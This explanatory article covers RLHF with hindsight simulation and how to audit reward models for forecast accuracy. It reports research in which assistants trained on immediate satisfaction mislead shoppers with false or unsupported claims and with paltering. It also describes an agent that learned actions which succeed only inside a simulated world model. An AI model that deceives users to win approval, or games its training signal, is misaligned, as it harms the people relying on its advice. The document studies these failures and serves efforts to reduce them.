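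Partial hindsight did not penalize one kind of misleading answer. A customer asked for an affordable dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only one model had them, at $950, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 machine, found that its racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. True utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper machine, but for most real advice it would require simulating every option the user turned down.

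### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. They had trained both versions with DPO, one on immediate labels and the other on partial-hindsight labels. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per version in each. Participants chose what to ask from a short menu, read answers the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

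| | Immediate labels | Hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' ratings before the outcome were almost the same, so a company that surveyed its customers at the end of each chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. People's immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the honest assistant but not for the other.

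The differences after the outcome are large, and the hindsight version was consistently ahead across the ten scenarios. However, the significance tests treat participants as independent, even though those in the same scenario read answers to the same questions about the same products. Ten scenarios are also a small sample of shopping situations, and participants did not spend their own money.

A separate study checked whether the AI rater agreed with people. Thirty participants judged each of ten training scenarios, and the AI rater's preference matched the majority's in all ten. It made the same purchase decisions as people 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

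### Does the honesty carry over?

Liang and colleagues also ran the shopping-trained models, with no further training, on general tests of truthfulness and privacy. These included HaluEval, which measures whether a model can recognise made-up content, and TrustLLM, a wider set of tests.

| Measure | Original model | Immediate labels | Hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval accuracy, questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
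| HaluEval accuracy, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval accuracy, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM accuracy, average of four made-up-content tests | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 62% | 58% | 71% |

The hindsight version also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and its answers shifted slightly less when the user's stated preferences changed. On HaluEval's questions, it beats the original model by only one point, so nearly all of its lead over the version trained on immediate labels comes from the harm those labels did. Its gain over the original is clearer on TrustLLM.

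All these questions already have known answers. The gains suggest that the model became more careful with facts, but they aren't evidence about whether it would forecast better.

### Indifference to the truth

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate satisfaction had affected the assistants. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech meant to influence people without regard to whether it is true. He distinguished it from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to deny it.

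They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the assistant's table listed the cheapest product as having the feature the user wanted; in another, it listed the product as lacking the feature; and in the third, the entry was left unspecified. The table below shows how often Llama-3-8B told the user that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant could see | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
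|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The unspecified row is the closest to a forecast, because the assistant had no way to determine the answer. Training raised the rate of unsupported claims in that row by 64 percentage points, compared with 56 points when the assistant had information showing that the claim was false. Llama-2-7B changed similarly.

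Had the assistant forgotten how to read the table? To find out, the researchers asked it separately, in a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and used the probability of its reply as a measure of its belief. They then defined a Bullshit Index:

1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim to the user|

The index is 0 if a model's claims perfectly match its beliefs or perfectly contradict them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs seemed largely intact, but its claims to users depended on them less. The researchers acknowledge that the probability of a one-digit reply may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

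Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" also became more common, by 27 percentage points, so training on immediate ratings doesn't simply remove hedges. One trained assistant recommended a vacuum cleaner as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" for a HEPA filter. The listing didn't specify the filter, so the hedge was accurate, but the advice was still poor because another model definitely had one.

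The most harmful habit after training was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. Before training, an answer that paltered was associated with 0.49 less true utility than one that didn't, other things being equal. After training, it was associated with 0.89 less.

Raters are badly placed to catch paltering. When 1,200 people judged whether answers contained paltering or three other forms of misleading language, their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They saw the conversations but not the facts the assistant had been given, and paltering depends on leaving such facts out.

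The effects were much smaller outside the shopping task. Across 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, the four forms of misleading language each rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points. The group's project page for *Machine Bullshit* recommends hindsight simulation as a remedy, but the paper measured these forms only in models trained on immediate feedback, so it doesn't show how much hindsight simulation would reduce them.

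These results don't show that assistants generally leave people worse off. Liang and colleagues trained small models only on immediate satisfaction, in a setting where a false claim could easily win a sale, whereas commercial assistants get many other kinds of training. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's decisions more accurate on average.

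### When no table holds the answer

In the shopping experiments, the simulator only had to check a table to see whether the chosen television had 8K. No table records whether a merger will close in June, so the world model has to forecast the outcome.

If the developer scores forecasts against simulated outcomes, the assistant does best by matching the simulator's probability, whatever the true chance is. Suppose the true chance is 70% but the simulator produces the event 90% of the time. A forecast of 90% then has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and a forecast of 70% has 0.13, where lower is better. A market price used as a proxy has the same limitation, but traders have money at stake and fresh information.

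One advantage of a simulation over a real outcome is that a developer can repeat it. A rater who sees the merger close in a single simulation will probably favour the 90% answer, as people do with real results. A rater who learns that it closed in 70 of 100 simulations has a much better basis for choosing, provided the simulator is reasonably accurate.

Liang and colleagues also tried using Llama-2-7B as both assistant and simulator. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but PPO training with it still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger simulator and −0.71 using immediate ratings. A model can apparently help to correct its own tendency to mislead, at least when it can look up the consequences.

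A model probably can't teach itself anything new by simulating outcomes. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had three models choose among four actions in a text-based household game, in 1,590 situations where the researchers could calculate the best action. Showing a model the true result of each action raised its accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. Showing it results it had simulated itself changed its accuracy by −1.2 to +0.1 points. Simulations written by a stronger model raised the weakest model's accuracy by 5 points.

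The simulations were often too optimistic. The weakest model described 86% of failed actions as having worked. In one case it was already at a rubbish bin and predicted that walking to the same bin would reveal the CD it needed, when nothing would happen. Over whole games, self-simulation helped one of the larger models, which completed 90.3% of them instead of 81.3%, but just showing it again what it had already seen produced two thirds of that gain.

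Chen and Chen used simulations to choose actions, not to train a model, so their result doesn't contradict the one with Llama-2-7B. Together, the two results suggest that self-simulation could stop a model from giving a figure of 90% when its own estimate is 70%, but wouldn't correct a mistaken estimate of 90%.

A developer who wants better estimates needs a simulator with better information. Hiding the assistant's answer keeps the simulator independent, but it also hides any evidence the assistant found. One compromise would be to give the simulator the documents the assistant read, but not the conclusions it drew from them.

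Advice also requires predictions about the user. Liang and colleagues note that people value the same outcome differently, and suggest tailoring simulations to individuals. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts a person's reactions from their history. When the researchers changed a user's five-star ratings in a category to one star, the predicted interest in related items dropped sharply. This indicates that the simulator uses the history, but predicting interest in an item is not the same as predicting whether someone will be glad of a career move five years later.

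### Plans with many stages

A fundraising plan is harder to simulate than a purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture a process with many stages, and leave that problem to future work.

Errors accumulate over a simulation, so a simulator that gets each of ten stages right 95% of the time gets the whole sequence right only about 60% of the time. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) studies how to predict a machine learning program's performance without running it. It points out that a model trained to reproduce a program's entire log learns mostly about routine progress messages, because only a few words of the log give the final score. The paper constructs a case in which such a model always ranks a program worth 0.3 above one worth 0.8, while a model trained only on the final result ranks them correctly. For the fundraising plan, predicting directly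 whether donations will double may be safer than simulating three years of events.

Stopping the simulation early can also mislead raters, because they may undervalue preparatory steps. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested how an AI judge's scores changed as it saw more of what followed an action. In a household task that involved heating a mug, the judge gave low scores to going to the microwave (0.22) and opening it (0.18) when it saw only the immediate result of each step. Seeing the full sequence helped it identify that these steps made the heating possible. Similarly, a charity that spends its first year repairing its donor records could look unproductive in a one-year simulation.

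Uncertain plans also need more than one simulated future. In one variant of the method in *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), a model follows a chain of consequences until it reaches an unlikely event, then returns to the most likely earlier point and explores a different path from there.

The most serious difficulty is that simulating a plan requires giving the simulator the assistant's own text, whereas simulating a purchase requires only the product's name. That text can contain optimistic assumptions about how donors will respond, so the simulator's errors may depend on what the assistant writes, which undermines the argument that an imperfect simulator is harmless.

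In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping agent inside a simulated website. A world model wrote each page in response to the agent's actions and decided whether the final purchase met the requirements. They then repeated the agent's actions on the actual test website. After 30 training updates, 37 of 1,024 attempts had succeeded in the simulation but failed on the website. After 75 updates, the number had risen to 131. The number that failed in the simulation but succeeded on the website stayed between 8 and 12. The agent was increasingly learning to do things that succeeded only in the simulation.

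The same experiment partly supports Liang and colleagues' argument about harmless errors. Mao and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, so an error that affects every attempt equally cancels out. But the error did this in only 12 of the 434 groups that contained a simulator error. In the rest, it changed which attempts the training encouraged. The direction of the errors also varies. In the household game that Chen and Chen used, Mao and colleagues' simulator wrongly reported failure about twice as often as it wrongly reported success.

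Checking some simulated outcomes against real ones helped. Mao and colleagues started with an agent trained only in simulation, then replaced the simulated verdicts for a quarter of the groups with real ones. The agent then succeeded in 55% of 500 test tasks when they chose those groups at random, and in 62% when they chose the groups where a correction would probably change the training most. Each check only required rerunning the agent's clicks, whereas checking a simulated fundraising plan would require a charity to carry it out.

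## Checking whether the trained reward favours accurate answers

A developer can test a reward model before using it to train a language model, regardless of how the labels were collected. The usual test is a public benchmark, but a good score is weak evidence that the reward model prefers accurate forecasts.

### What benchmark scores leave out

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five domains, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones and gets credit if it scores the good one highest, so guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues could tell which answer was good when they built the test. For example, they had two language models check the facts and verified the mathematics by hand.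 None of the six domains covers claims whose truth is only known later.

A model can also score well on the benchmark despite a strong preference for confident wording. The top-ranked model that Fein and colleagues tested scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2, and 89.3% after they removed its bias against hedging. On their own questions, the bias had lowered the model's accuracy by 27 percentage points when the right answer contained a hedge. Presumably few of the benchmark's prompts pair a hedged right answer with a direct wrong one. If 2% did, a 27-point drop on those would lower the total by only about half a point. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, comes closer to testing for this bias. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), it measures whether reward models' scores reflect subtle changes in content and are unaffected by differences in style.

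Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and how well the reward model picked the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models, and high-scoring ones often didn't help if they came from a different model family than the language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with poorer results after RLHF.

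Several 2026 studies test the calibration of reward models as well as their accuracy. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) turned each model's scores for the four RewardBench 2 answers into probabilities and compared these with how often each answer was correct. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 5.2% for its best model on the original RewardBench, and *WildReward* (2026) reports an error below 3% after fitting a correction on half of its test data.

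All three compare the reward model's confidence with a benchmark's labels, not with later events. If 60% of raters prefer the more confident answer about a merger, and the reward model predicts that 60% will, it is perfectly calibrated to their preferences, but training on its scores can still make nearly every answer confident.

### Matched pairs

A team can start the audit before any outcomes are known. It takes a few hundred forecasts and writes two versions of each, one plain and one hedged or emphatic, with the same claim, probability and reasons. It then compares their rewards. The average gap should be close to zero, and the reward fails the check if it consistently favours the firmer version. The size of gap that matters depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF. With β at 0.1, a gap of only 0.02 shifts an even mix of the two styles to 55% firm answers at the optimum.

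The team could find suitable wording in the lists in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which include hedges such as "perhaps" and emphatic words such as "definitely". But the hedges also include "likely" and "probably", which are part of the estimate in a forecast, so removing them would change the claim.

Adding a hedge also makes an answer longer, which can change its reward. When Fein and colleagues made correct mathematics answers much wordier, the four newer reward models became 7 to 25 points less accurate at choosing them over wrong ones. The team should therefore pad the plain version with a neutral phrase of about the same length.

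Next, the team scores the merger answer with a stated probability of 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, keeping the rest of the wording fixed. Nobody knows the ideal reward curve for a single question, but the probability with the highest reward should vary sensibly across questions and lie in the middle for uncertain events. If the reward is nearly always highest at 0% or 100%, it favours overconfidence.

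In a harder version of this test, Leng and colleagues attached a low confidence score to the better of two answers and a high one to the worse. Reward models that had usually picked the better answer without these scores now chose the worse one far more often.

The team should run these tests on the kinds of claims its users ask about, because the bias varies by subject. One of Fein and colleagues' reward models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on one set of general questions, but only 6% of the time on school mathematics.

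Anyone who repairs the reward model should repeat these checks afterwards. When Fein and colleagues fully removed the internal signal for stated confidence from the top-ranked model, the correlation between the confidence it preferred and its correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing half the signal left the correlation unchanged.

### Comparing rewards with later outcomes

Matched pairs can show that a reward model favours confidence, but to test whether it favours accuracy, the team needs questions that resolved after the training data ended for every model involved: the reward model, the language model that writes the forecasts and any AI rater. If the reward model's training data included the outcomes, it may seem to favour accuracy when it is only matching answers to those outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's published cutoff date may cover only the original training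 text, while preference data collected later contains some newer information. It is safer to use events from after the model's release.

The language model gives several forecasts for each question, using only documents from before the forecast date. The team records the reward for each forecast and computes its Brier score from the outcome. It should compare only forecasts for the same question, because Brier scores depend on how hard the question is and preference training doesn't fix the absolute level of the rewards. For each pair, the team takes the differences in reward and in Brier score, then correlates the two across questions.

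Even a perfect reward would correlate only weakly with Brier scores, because single outcomes are so noisy. Suppose every event has a 70% chance and every pair contains forecasts of 70% and 90%, in random order. If the reward always ranks the 70% forecast higher by the same amount, the first forecast's advantage in reward has a correlation of just 0.21 with its advantage in Brier score. If the reward always ranks the 90% forecast higher instead, the correlation is −0.21. So the team should judge its result against a ceiling of around 0.21, not against 1.

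A related test more closely resembles training. The language model writes 16 forecasts for each question, and the team keeps the one with the highest reward. If the selected forecasts have worse Brier scores and more extreme probabilities than the average forecast, training on the reward will probably make the model less accurate.

The team should repeat the test with answers from later versions of the language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a reward model's scores drift as the language model changes during reinforcement learning, so a calibration fitted at the start goes out of date.

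### How many questions the test needs

In the merger example, the 70% answer's Brier score is better than the 90% answer's by 0.32 if the merger fails and worse by 0.08 if it closes. Its average advantage is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this advantage (80% power) in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The number of independent questions it needs is

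(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The 60 mergers mentioned earlier give the better answer a 95% chance of coming out ahead, but a small lead is often not statistically significant.

If the team kept only the win-or-lose labels from a lottery, the better answer would win 52% of them, and the team would need about 4,900 questions. The number of questions needed grows quickly as the two answers get closer together, whether the team uses Brier scores or lottery labels. When one answer states the true chance p and the other is off by d, the team needs about 7.85 × 4p(1 − p)/d² questions with Brier scores and about 7.85/d⁴ with lottery labels.

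| Answers compared, true chance 70% | Questions needed, Brier scores | Questions needed, lottery labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 165 | 4,900 |
| 70% and 80% | 660 | 78,000 |
| 70% and 74% | 4,100 | 3.1 million |

These figures apply to telling which of two answers is better, or to testing a reward model that always makes the same choice. A reward model that picks the better merger answer only 60% of the time gains a fifth of the advantage, so the team would need about 4,300 questions to detect that gain. The team would need far fewer if it compared forecasts with market prices from the time instead of with outcomes, but errors in those prices would then affect the test.

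The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose they come in groups of ten mergers that depend on the same regulator, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The number needed is then multiplied by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

which raises 165 to about 310. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8 and the team needs about 790 questions.

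A cause that affects every question is worse. If an election affects all the outcomes, so that each pair has a correlation of 0.05, a thousand questions contain no more information than 20 independent ones, and adding more hardly helps.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the danger with a single hidden coin toss that sets the chance of every event in a long series at either two-thirds or one-third. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should say 50% each time, which gives an expected log score of 0.69 per event (lower is better). Always saying 67% gives an expected score of 0.64 if the coin lands one way and 0.87 if it lands the other. Saying 50% is therefore best on average, but over a long series, either a forecaster who always says 67% or one who always says 33% will almost certainly score better. In the same way, a reward model that favours answers assuming a particular election result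 could look accurate in an audit that covers only that election.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates must differ, because forecasts made before the same election can all depend on who wins it, even if they resolve on different dates.

### Calibration after each training stage

Lamparth and colleagues found that a biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident language model, so the team has to test the language model too. It puts the same resolved questions to the original model, the version fine-tuned on example answers, the version after preference training, and any later versions. If stated confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy, the model has failed the test, and the training stage where this happens is the likely cause.

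Preference labels may not be the cause of a model's overconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that training models only on whether their answers are correct, as developers do for mathematics and code, makes them systematically overconfident. If a model's confidence jumps during that training, better preference labels won't fix the cause.

Calibration error alone can be misleading. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for one of their two models, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. In one of these, on school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. The error fell because the model got better at mathematics, even though it became slightly more confident. The team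 should therefore report average confidence and accuracy separately, along with the Brier score.

The check should also cover the spread of stated probabilities. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models tend to give the same few high values whether they are right or wrong. Such a model may have a low calibration error on easy questions even though its stated probabilities don't show which answers are doubtful.

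The prompt and the measure of confidence have to stay the same at every stage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that different ways of asking a model for a confidence number sometimes gave very different calibration. It also found that RLHF can worsen the calibration of the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and that for several commercial models the stated numbers were better calibrated than these probabilities. A team that switched between stated numbers and assigned probabilities from one stage to the next could mistake the difference for an effect of training.

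The measure should be a proper scoring rule. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a training penalty equal to the absolute difference between a model's confidence and the correctness of its answer (1 if correct, 0 if not). This penalty is not a proper scoring rule, and as an audit measure it would favour the 90% merger answer over the 70% one.

### Auditing the labels themselves

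If the reward model fails, the team needs to know whether the labels are at fault or the reward model learned them badly. It can find out by giving raters pairs of forecasts on questions that have already resolved, preferably obscure ones whose outcomes the raters are unlikely to know. Raters follow their usual instructions but read only documents from before the forecast date, since an ordinary web search would reveal the answer. Afterwards, they report any outcomes they already knew, and the team drops their labels for those questions.

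For each label, the team subtracts the chosen answer's Brier score from the rejected answer's, and then averages the differences. A positive average means the labels favour accuracy, an average near zero means they contain little information about it, and a clearly negative average means raters prefer the worse forecasts. On pairs like the merger answers, raters who always choose 70% would average 0.04, and raters who always choose 90% would average −0.04. Counting how often raters chose the forecast that came closer would give the wrong result, for the same reason that closer-wins labels do.

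Using more raters per question is no substitute for using more questions. If five raters each label the same 165 mergers, there are 825 labels but only 165 outcomes to check them against.

The team then has the reward model score the same pairs. If the raters do well and the reward model does badly, the team should look for a pattern that the reward model has exaggerated, such as the mild dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data. If both do badly, the team needs a different rating procedure or training on outcomes. If both do well but the language model is still overconfident, another part of its training is probably the cause.

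### Other pitfalls of past questions

The leaks that spoil training on past events can also spoil an audit, and removing pages with late dates doesn't catch all of them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date only became strongly associated with politics in 2021. The search engine seems to have used later knowledge to rank old pages. A simple keyword search over an archive would avoid this, though it may find less useful evidence.

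Calibration can get worse as forecasts become more useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but is more informative and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

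The Brier score gives little weight to rare events. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a 50% chance of "yes" and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10, and lower scores are better. This matters if users ask about unlikely disasters, because a reward model could fail to account for those risks and still pass the audit. They recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

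The log score is more sensitive to errors about rare events, but also to mistakes in recording outcomes. Suppose the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues' formula then implies that a forecaster who knows every true chance would score better by keeping every forecast between 9% and 91%. An audit with such errors could fail a reward model for correctly preferring a forecast of 98%, so someone should check the recorded outcome by hand whenever a very confident forecast seems wrong.

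The questions may also differ from what users ask. In a set of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. A reward model could do well on these and still favour overconfident answers about mergers or careers. The team should therefore choose questions in proportion to how often its users ask about each subject, and report results for each subject separately, with enough questions in each to detect a difference.
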